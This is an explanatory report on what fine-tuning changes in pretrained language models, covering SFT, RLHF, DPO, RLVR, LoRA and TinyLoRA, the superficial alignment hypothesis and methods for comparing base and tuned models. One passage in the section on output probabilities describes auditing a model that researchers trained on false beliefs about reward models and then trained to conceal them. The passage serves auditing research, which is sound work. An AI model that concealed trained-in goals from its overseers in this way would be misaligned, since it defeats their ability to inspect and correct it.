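# What fine-tuning changes in pretrained language models and what it leaves unchanged

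## Pretraining, fine-tuning and how each changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on narrower data or towards a narrower objective, so that it follows instructions, suits a field such as medicine, or reasons at length before it answers. The whole sequence of fine-tuning stages is called post-training.

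Post-training used to take much less compute than pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base model. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts post-training's share of compute at roughly 5% and says it has since grown dramatically.

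### What a base model does with a question

Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until the model assigns high probability to real text. This objective doesn't require the model to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. That is a sensible prediction, since a web page containing one such question is often a quiz. The answer may still be stored in the weights, and a prompt such as "The capital of France is" will usually elicit it.

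Lambert also gives real outputs from two models for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the right name but differ in the text around it.

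### The kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The data are prompts paired with answers that the model should imitate, and the loss is the one from pretraining, summed over the answer's tokens only:

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model still reads the prompt's tokens, but they contribute nothing to the loss, so it learns to write answers rather than users' questions. Developers wrap every example in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. They end each prompt with the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. They also update the model's weights in smaller steps than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. The resulting instruction-tuned model answers the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris."

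Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers that somebody has to write. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, and preference fine-tuning uses those judgements. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model generates pairs of answers and raters choose between them. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number r for a prompt and answer. They assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and they fit r to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

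In the last stage of RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights to increase

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the model at the start of this stage and p is the model in training. The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over answers y drawn from p. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as p puts weight on answers that are improbable under p₀. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out one reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it was trained on. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a more fundamental reason. Even with a flawless reward, the optimum of unpenalised training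 is a model that produces only the top-scoring answer.

Suppose an SFT model is asked for the capital of France and divides its probability among three replies: "Paris", "The capital of France is Paris", and that same sentence followed by a paragraph on the Seine. If raters prefer the sentence alone, preference fine-tuning makes that reply more likely. All three replies are correct, so the training can change only how the model answers. On harder questions, raters can also reward correct answers over wrong ones.

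Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, takes the same comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b its loss is

loss = − log σ( β log[p(a)/p₀(a)] − β log[p(b)/p₀(b)] )

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer rises relative to that of the rejected one, with each measured against its starting value. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get larger updates. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, and some developers add an SFT term to prevent that.

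Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check. Each training problem has a known answer or a test. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final number from its answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check runs the model's program against unit tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the optimiser makes the successful ones more probable. This cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times over the same problems, whereas SFT passes over its data once or twice. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each answer against the others in its group. According to *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of how RLVR changes model weights, GRPO opened many domains to RLVR. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan,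 Liang and Lin, 2026) treats RLHF and RLVR as one formal problem and finds that they differ mainly in what the reward means and very little in the algorithm.

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from them, because they all get the same reward. Many developers therefore sample the starting model first, say 16 times per problem. They keep the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time, so this kind of RLVR starts from things the model already does sometimes.

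Distillation is SFT on answers written by another, usually stronger, model. The loss is the same as in other SFT, and a small model can learn to reason at length this way without any reinforcement learning of its own. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes the answers and the other model (the teacher) supplies the training signal on them. Several developers now train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then use on-policy distillation to combine them into one final model. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had nine such teachers.

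When comparing these methods, the source of the training text may matter more than the form of the loss. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey around this point. SFT and ordinary distillation use text from outside the model, so they can train it on answers it would almost never have written. RLHF and RLVR use the model's own text, so they correct mistakes it actually makes, but they depend on the model producing something worth rewarding. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and so belongs with the first group, although the answers often come from an earlier version of the model.

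Any of these objectives can be used to train all the weights or only a few. A LoRA adapter freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, XYᵀ, training only X and Y. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites 37.7 million trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion in total, and a fall in memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, with comparable results on the tasks tested. After training, the developer can merge the adapter into W or keep it separate and swap it for another.

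### What KL-penalised training does to probabilities

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, and it is worth deriving because much of the dispute over fine-tuning turns on it. Fix one prompt, and write p₀(y) for the old probability of an answer, p(y) for the new one and r(y) for its reward. Training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)]

Now define a third distribution q by multiplying each old probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by the total Z, so that the results add up to 1:

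q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[q(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the p₀ terms cancel:

β log Z − β Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The best new model is therefore q, which gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

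Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps. DPO rearranges the same formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels the term β log Z and leaves the expression inside the DPO loss.

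Suppose the old model answers a problem correctly with probability 0.10, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5, the weight of right answers is multiplied by e², about 7.39, and the weight of wrong answers stays the same. The new probability of a right answer is 0.739/(0.739 + 0.9), or about 0.45. With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, about 54.6, and the new probability is 0.86. The table adds a smaller β and two lower starting probabilities.

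| Old probability of a right answer | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 0.25 | New, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | above 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training at β = 0.5 raises the probability of a right answer only to 0.45, even though every right answer earns a point. Moving all the way to certainty would incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, about 1.15, for a reward of 1, which is worse than not moving at all. Training multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so if one correct solution was four times as probable as another before training, it still is afterwards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward.

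The bottom row of the table has attracted the most attention. It shows that an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This does not by itself show that such training can only bring out what the base model already contained, because language models give almost no answer a probability of exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore work with "effective support", the set of answers the model produces with more than some small threshold probability. In practice, sampling sets that threshold. In 16 attempts, a right answer with probability 0.10 turns up at least once 81% of the time. A right answer with probability 0.001 turns up less than 2% of the time, so the optimiser will rarely have anything to reinforce.

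Small changes per token can also add up to a large change over a whole answer. If a model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00003. Raising each token's probability to 0.99, perhaps by training on other problems that use the same steps, raises the solution's to 0.37. The derivation does not capture this effect because it treats every prompt separately and lets the new model be any distribution, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. Many RLVR runs also drop the KL penalty, so the finite multipliers in the table do not apply to them. The formula is best read as a description of what the objective pushes the model toward. Whether reweighting limits what a model can learn to solve by reasoning is an empirical question, which the section on reasoning over many attempts discusses.

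### Ability, habit and dependability

The worked example also helps separate three questions that people often confuse when they say fine-tuning has made a model better. In this report, ability is what the model can do given many attempts or a well-chosen prompt, habit is what it usually does when somebody simply asks, and dependability is how reliably it does the task across repeated attempts and different wordings.

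The old model could solve the problem but usually got it wrong, with a success probability of 0.10 per attempt. Training at β = 0.25 raises that probability to 0.86. If ability is measured by whether at least one of 16 attempts is correct, training adds fairly little, because the old model already succeeded in 81% of such batches. The trained model is much more reliable but still not reliable enough for many uses, since its chance of giving ten right answers in a row is about 22%. The calculation also does not cover reworded versions of the problem, where the starting probability may be quite different.

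Many papers draw part of this distinction in their own terms. Rafailov and colleagues separate a model's wide knowledge and abilities from the behaviour that developers want to select. In their example, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that makes new behaviour possible from training that changes the probability of behaviour the model could already produce, and they stress that one method can do either. SFT may teach a model something it would never have produced, or may only set its tone. Dependability is the hardest of the three to achieve. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that pretrained models have broad capabilities but generally need post-training to perform a particular task accurately and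 reliably. Pan and colleagues still describe models' reasoning as inconsistent after such training.

Lambert has long favoured the "elicitation" view that post-training mostly draws out potential the base model already has. He rejects the stronger claim, known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that alignment is largely a matter of style. He now expects even the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training, not for the compute-heavy post-training of frontier models. His evidence includes OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But an average of single attempts doesn't show whether the second version can solve problems that the first could not solve in a hundred tries, or always solves problems that the first solved a third of the time.

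## How little added information is enough to adapt a pretrained model

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Lambert rejects, comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment at Meta. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The team trained LLaMA 65B with SFT on exactly 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, most of them from forums and how-to sites, totaling about 750,000 tokens.

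Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In further experiments on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers helped, while more examples of the same kind hardly did. All of these results are based on ratings of chat replies, not on checking answers against known solutions.

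Other researchers found different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Some trained very few parameters, for example with a LoRA adapter, which often has less than 1% as many weights as the model. Others trained none and got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully written prompt. It is hard to compare a thousand training examples with a million adapter weights or a page of prompt. The hypothesis was also stated without defining "knowledge" or "capabilities".

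### Measuring an adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three kinds of evidence into one unit. They define a task T by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is

C(T, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

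The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is defined in the same way, except that the program can also read a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task. A self-contained program that solves 90% of school maths problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to interpret English as well as calculate, but it might be short if it could use a language model. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the score against the length rather than setting a threshold for "simple".

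No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so they build programs in three ways and keep the best at each length:

- A data program contains some compressed training examples. When it runs, it decompresses them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- An adapter program contains the finished weights of a LoRA adapter and attaches them to the model.
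- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, usually a few solved examples, and puts it in front of every question.

The Python script counts towards the length, but the standard libraries do not. The program uses the model itself for compression. Arithmetic coding can store a text y in about −log₂ p(y) bits, where p(y) is the probability the model gives it. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 takes 100 bits. Picking the same tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 without a model would take about 1,700 bits. Examples therefore take fewer bits the closer they are to what the model would have written anyway.

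The experiments used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%. The script takes up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits of such a short program, which leaves less than 200 bytes for information about mathematics. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Prompts worked best in the shortest programs, small sets of training examples in medium-length programs, and adapters in the longest.

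| Starting model | Program length | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 32B, base | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo3 32B, base | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B, base | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, base | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-trained | about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) | close to 82.8%, its best |

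The figure for the SmolLM3 base model is about the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program that reaches its best score amounts to a new copy of the model. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits makes little difference to the score. No program got a randomly initialised Olmo3 7B past 1.1% on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a high score possible and that, after post-training, very little added information is needed to reach it.

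All these lengths are upper bounds. When a base model seems to need gigabytes, a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. At least part of the drop after post-training comes from the training data, because the post-training mixes for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for GSM8K and for IFEval, the instruction-following test. The length also covers only the finished program, not the training used to find it. The adapters were trained on a set of 395,000 maths problems, so even a short program can take a lot of training to find.

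### Objections from mathematics

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a few examples leave a model far from its best performance. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require linking several facts. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, and on GSM8K it was still rising when all 7,500 training problems had been used.

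They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of cases. This weakens the original evidence, because it shows that a judge can prefer the model that gets more answers wrong.

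To see what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. A correlation they cite in support is weaker than it looks, because in mathematics the total number of mistakes tracks reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) only slightly more closely than formatting errors (r² = 0.93), and the comparison covers only a handful of training sizes.

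Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to be stated for a particular score. Their 151-kilobyte program brings Olmo3 32B to 78.4%, and much longer programs score barely higher, so the last points may need far more information than all the earlier ones. That is a fair answer, but it means giving up the corollary that made LIMA attractive to developers, that a small data set is all they need. Both sides measure accuracy on single attempts, so their results don't show whether the later gains are new ability or more dependable use of old ability.

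A different objection concerns where in the network the change takes place. A language model turns the text so far into a vector of activations, and its output layer, a single matrix, turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything below the output layer of LLaMA2 base models and trained only that layer to imitate LLaMA2-chat, the instruction-tuned version. This training can make some words more likely than others, but it cannot change how the model processes the text, so they call whatever it recovers superficial.

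The new output layer recovered all of the chat model's improvement on tests of harmful and toxic replies, and an average of 58% of its improvement in mathematics over the two model sizes tested. On GSM8K, the 7B base model scored 3.7%, the version with the new layer 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. In one problem, the task is to find the total cost of several dozen donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes. The base model only adds up the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it sets out the steps and correctly calculates the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model gets the right total.

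Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that layer. They measure how much information a change requires, whereas Chen and colleagues test where in the network it happens. LLaMA2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, so a change confined to it can still be large. Chen and colleagues' result is still evidence that part of what post-training does for arithmetic happens deeper in the network, however few bits might specify it. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training reduced the information available at the position where Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think give their answers. It therefore accepts the hypothesis for how models represent a text, but not for the model as a whole.

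### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest adapter that still improves a model. Even at rank 1, an ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million trainable parameters, because its thin matrices must be as long as the weight matrices they modify. Their method, TinyLoRA, avoids this by building the adapter out of the frozen weights:

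W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps the top two directions. Each P is a fixed 2 by 2 matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole network can have as few as one, and thirteen take up 26 bytes.

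Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with adapters of the same sizes reached 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

Morris and colleagues' explanation is that SFT doesn't show the model which features of an example matter, so the model has to fit the wording and layout along with the method. In RLVR, the only outside information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt. Three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts each make 90,000 attempts, which carry at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Features of an answer that are unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis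 and note that SFT might behave differently on text the model itself had written.

The 76% baseline may understate the model's ability before fine-tuning. Under another evaluation set-up in the same paper, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters adds less than 4 points. Much of the headline gain may therefore come from changes in how the model presents its answers. Harder tests give better evidence. Training 13 parameters on difficult competition problems raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

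This model was also already instruction-tuned, which matters because Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training is what makes such short adaptations sufficient. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, including base models. They replaced GRPO with a search that tries values for the parameters, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With four parameters or fewer, this search matched or beat GRPO's gains at about 30% of the training compute. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models need about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and they mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer parameters.

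A developer can also train a larger set of weights first and then compress the result. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports four pairs of base and RL-trained models in which a LoRA adapter, distilled from the trained model on only 100 problems, matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did the same with TinyLoRA, covering programming, general knowledge and database queries as well as mathematics. Their tiny adapters for Qwen3.5-4B kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the RL-trained teachers. On-policy distillation also worked better than applying RLVR to the tiny adapter directly. It gives a signal at every token, as SFT does, but on text that the student wrote. This suggests that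 SFT struggles with tiny adapters more because the text is unfamiliar than because the signal is dense.

A short update also makes it possible to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new problems. There are at most 2ᶜ different updates of C bits, so when C is small, training is unlikely to find one that fits the training problems by luck. The guaranteed accuracy is the training accuracy minus a penalty, whose main term is roughly √(C ln 2 / 2m), where m is the number of training problems. With 450,000 problems, this term is about 6 percentage points for an update of 5,000 bits, but over 100 points for an adapter of 10 million bits, which leaves no guarantee. In that study, the guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's, but they hold only for new problems from the same distribution as the training set.

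### Sparse updates

At first sight, RL also seems to change little in a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. RL, in which the paper includes DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were in almost every matrix. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the RL runs with all other weights frozen, they obtained nearly the same weights as in the original runs.

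Later work traces much of this sparsity to rounding. Most developers run their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight changes only if the update exceeds about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical RL update is about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same bfloat16 value. The small updates accumulate in a more precise copy of the weights. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), almost all the weights in that copy can change while almost all the rounded ones stay the same.

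Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. RL still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. The locations of the visible changes still followed a pattern. Five RL runs from the same model, on different data, altered the same weights more often than chance would predict.

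A sparse update can still take many bits to describe. Listing which tenth of 7 billion weights changed takes about 3.3 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, unless the positions follow a pattern that allows them to be compressed. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates to most matrices have almost full rank, whereas a TinyLoRA update has rank two at most. The weights that RL changes when it can change all of them are therefore a poor guide to how few numbers would have been enough to adapt the model.

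### Why a small update can have a large effect

An update can be small when the model can already produce the desired behaviour, because the update only has to select it. Selecting one of a thousand behaviours takes ten bits, however complicated the behaviour is. Morris and colleagues suggest that something similar happens on GSM8K, where the model may already have the knowledge and need only a different style, such as longer solutions.

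Suppose a model answers immediately 90% of the time, with 30% accuracy, and works step by step the other 10% of the time, with 90% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 36%. Training that swaps the two proportions raises this to 84% without improving either method. If a single token determines which method the model uses, the swap requires changing the difference between two of the network's output scores by about 4.4. The later tokens follow from that choice because each new token depends on the text already generated. Chen and colleagues found that base and chat models differ most over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply. The section on style discusses this kind of comparison.

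TinyLoRA also uses the same few parameters to modify weight matrices in every layer. These changes affect the computation at every token, so even slight ones can add up by the time the network produces its output.

Random directions can work because a large network has a great many weight settings that do equally well on a task. If only one exact setting of 7 billion weights solved the task, a search along 13 random directions would certainly miss it. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost never hit a given point, but it will cross a given plane unless the two are parallel. Similarly, if a task places only a dozen or so conditions on the weights, the settings that satisfy them form a surface with only a dozen or so fewer dimensions than the whole space, and a random slice of about a dozen dimensions will usually cross it. Mathematicians call the smallest number of dimensions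 that is enough the intrinsic dimension of the task, and both Morris and colleagues and Kulkarni and colleagues connect their results to it.

A small update can also change a model's conduct far outside the training examples in ways the developer did not want, as the section on character and conduct describes. A small update is not enough when the pretrained model has nothing suitable for it to select. An unfamiliar 30-digit number takes about 100 bits to specify, so an update that teaches a model a million such numbers needs more than 12 megabytes for the digits alone.

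## Ways of measuring the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version

The simplest way to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version is to give both the same test and subtract the scores. The result depends on the test setup; Morris and colleagues' two GSM8K baselines for the same Qwen model, for example, were 12 points apart. Other methods compare the models' output probabilities, weights or activations. In the experiments below, researchers started with either a base model or an instruction-tuned model and trained it further. "Starting model" here refers to either one.

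### Test scores

A testing program sends a question, extracts an answer from the reply and compares it with the key. A base model can lose points at each step without being wrong. If the program wraps the question in a chat template, the base model has to process markers it may rarely have seen. Without the template, it may answer and then continue with a new question. GSM8K's reference solutions end with four hash marks and the final number, and a strict scoring program accepts only that ending. A base model that ends a correct solution with "so she has 18 eggs left" gets no credit.

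Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems but writes only half of those answers in the format the grading program accepts. It scores 30%. Fine-tuning that teaches only the format would raise the score to 60%, and the model's mathematical ability would appear to have doubled. A similar effect probably explains much of the jump on GSM8K that Vergara-Browne and colleagues obtained with their shortest programs.

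Testers can give the base model and its fine-tuned version the same prompt, but a plain prompt handicaps the tuned model and a chat template handicaps the base model. It is safer to run both models with both prompts and report all four scores. Testers can also put a few solved examples before the question so that the base model copies their layout. The examples may also teach it something about the task, in which case the score reflects both the model and the prompt.

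Testers can score multiple-choice questions without having the model write anything. They compute the probability p(y | x) that the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. This removes the format problem but favours short answers. A one-token answer with probability 0.3 beats a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6, because 0.6³ is only 0.216. Averaging the log-probability per token reverses this order. The method is also of little use for problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.

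Lenient marking accepts an answer in any format, for example by taking the last number in the reply. It can therefore credit a correct answer written as a sentence, but if the base model continues by inventing another problem, the last number may come from that problem instead. Reporting strict and lenient scores side by side gives a rough idea of how much of a gain from fine-tuning is due to format. Even with perfect marking, scores based on single attempts reflect what a model usually does more than what it can do, so some researchers sample many attempts and check whether any succeeds (pass@k).

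### Output probabilities

A test score reduces a whole reply to right or wrong. The probabilities behind the reply contain much more information. To compare them, the tester feeds the same text to both models and computes, at each position,

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/p₀(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the tuned model and p₀ the starting model. If the tuned model divides its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens and the starting model divides it equally, the divergence is 0.37. With the two models swapped it is 0.51, so a reported value means little without its direction. The choice of text matters too. On answers that the tuned model wrote, the values summed over an answer average out to the whole-answer divergence that the KL penalty in RLHF limits. On other text they don't.

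KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its importance. A switch from "Hello" to "Hi" can produce the same value as a switch from $894 to $694. To learn what changed, one has to look at which tokens gained probability.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models on ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the starting model's logits (the scores from which a model computes its probabilities) from the tuned model's, list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, and then count how often each token appears across the lists. About 1,000 texts of 30 tokens each are enough. They applied the method to a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about AI reward models and then trained to conceal them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched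 a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. A claim about colour words in Spanish replies showed up only when the text was Spanish or multilingual, so the method can miss changes that the chosen text doesn't trigger.

When a developer offers a model only through an interface that returns text, researchers cannot see even the logits. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text. A language model lists the differences between two models' replies to many prompts, a program groups similar differences, and a judge model checks each resulting hypothesis on pairs of replies. The method can find only differences that appear in replies to the chosen prompts.

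### Weights

If two models have the same architecture, a tester can subtract one set of weights from the other and add back a fraction α of the difference:

θ(α) = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)

A tester can scale the fine-tuning update by setting the model's weights to θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the starting weights and θ is the tuned weights. An α of 0 gives the starting model, 1 gives the tuned model, and values in between give a mixture. Values above 1 exaggerate the update. For a LoRA adapter, the difference θ − θ₀ is the product XYᵀ, so the tester only has to multiply that product by α.

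Testing the model at several values of α, the fraction of the fine-tuning update added to the base weights, shows how much of the update each behaviour requires. If a polite tone appears by α = 0.3 but accuracy in mathematics rises only after 0.7, a model at α = 0.5 would have the tone without the improvement in mathematics. Behaviour need not change in proportion to α, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and mixing the weights of two very different models can produce a model that performs worse than either. The method also does not identify which part of the update matters. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weight, activation and output differences on fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model and found that no single method was sufficient.

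### Crosscoders

Activations show what the two models compute on the way to an output. They are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so researchers try to break them down into recognisable concepts. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It is a small network that reads both models' activations at one layer for the same text. From these it computes a strength fⱼ for each of many thousands of "latents", nearly all of them zero for any given token. It then rebuilds both sets of activations from the same strengths:

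base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ aⱼ and chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ bⱼ

Each latent j has one vector for the base model, aⱼ, and one for the chat model, bⱼ. If the two are about equally long, both models use the concept. If aⱼ has shrunk to zero, the concept seems to exist only in the chat model, and early users assumed that fine-tuning had introduced such concepts.

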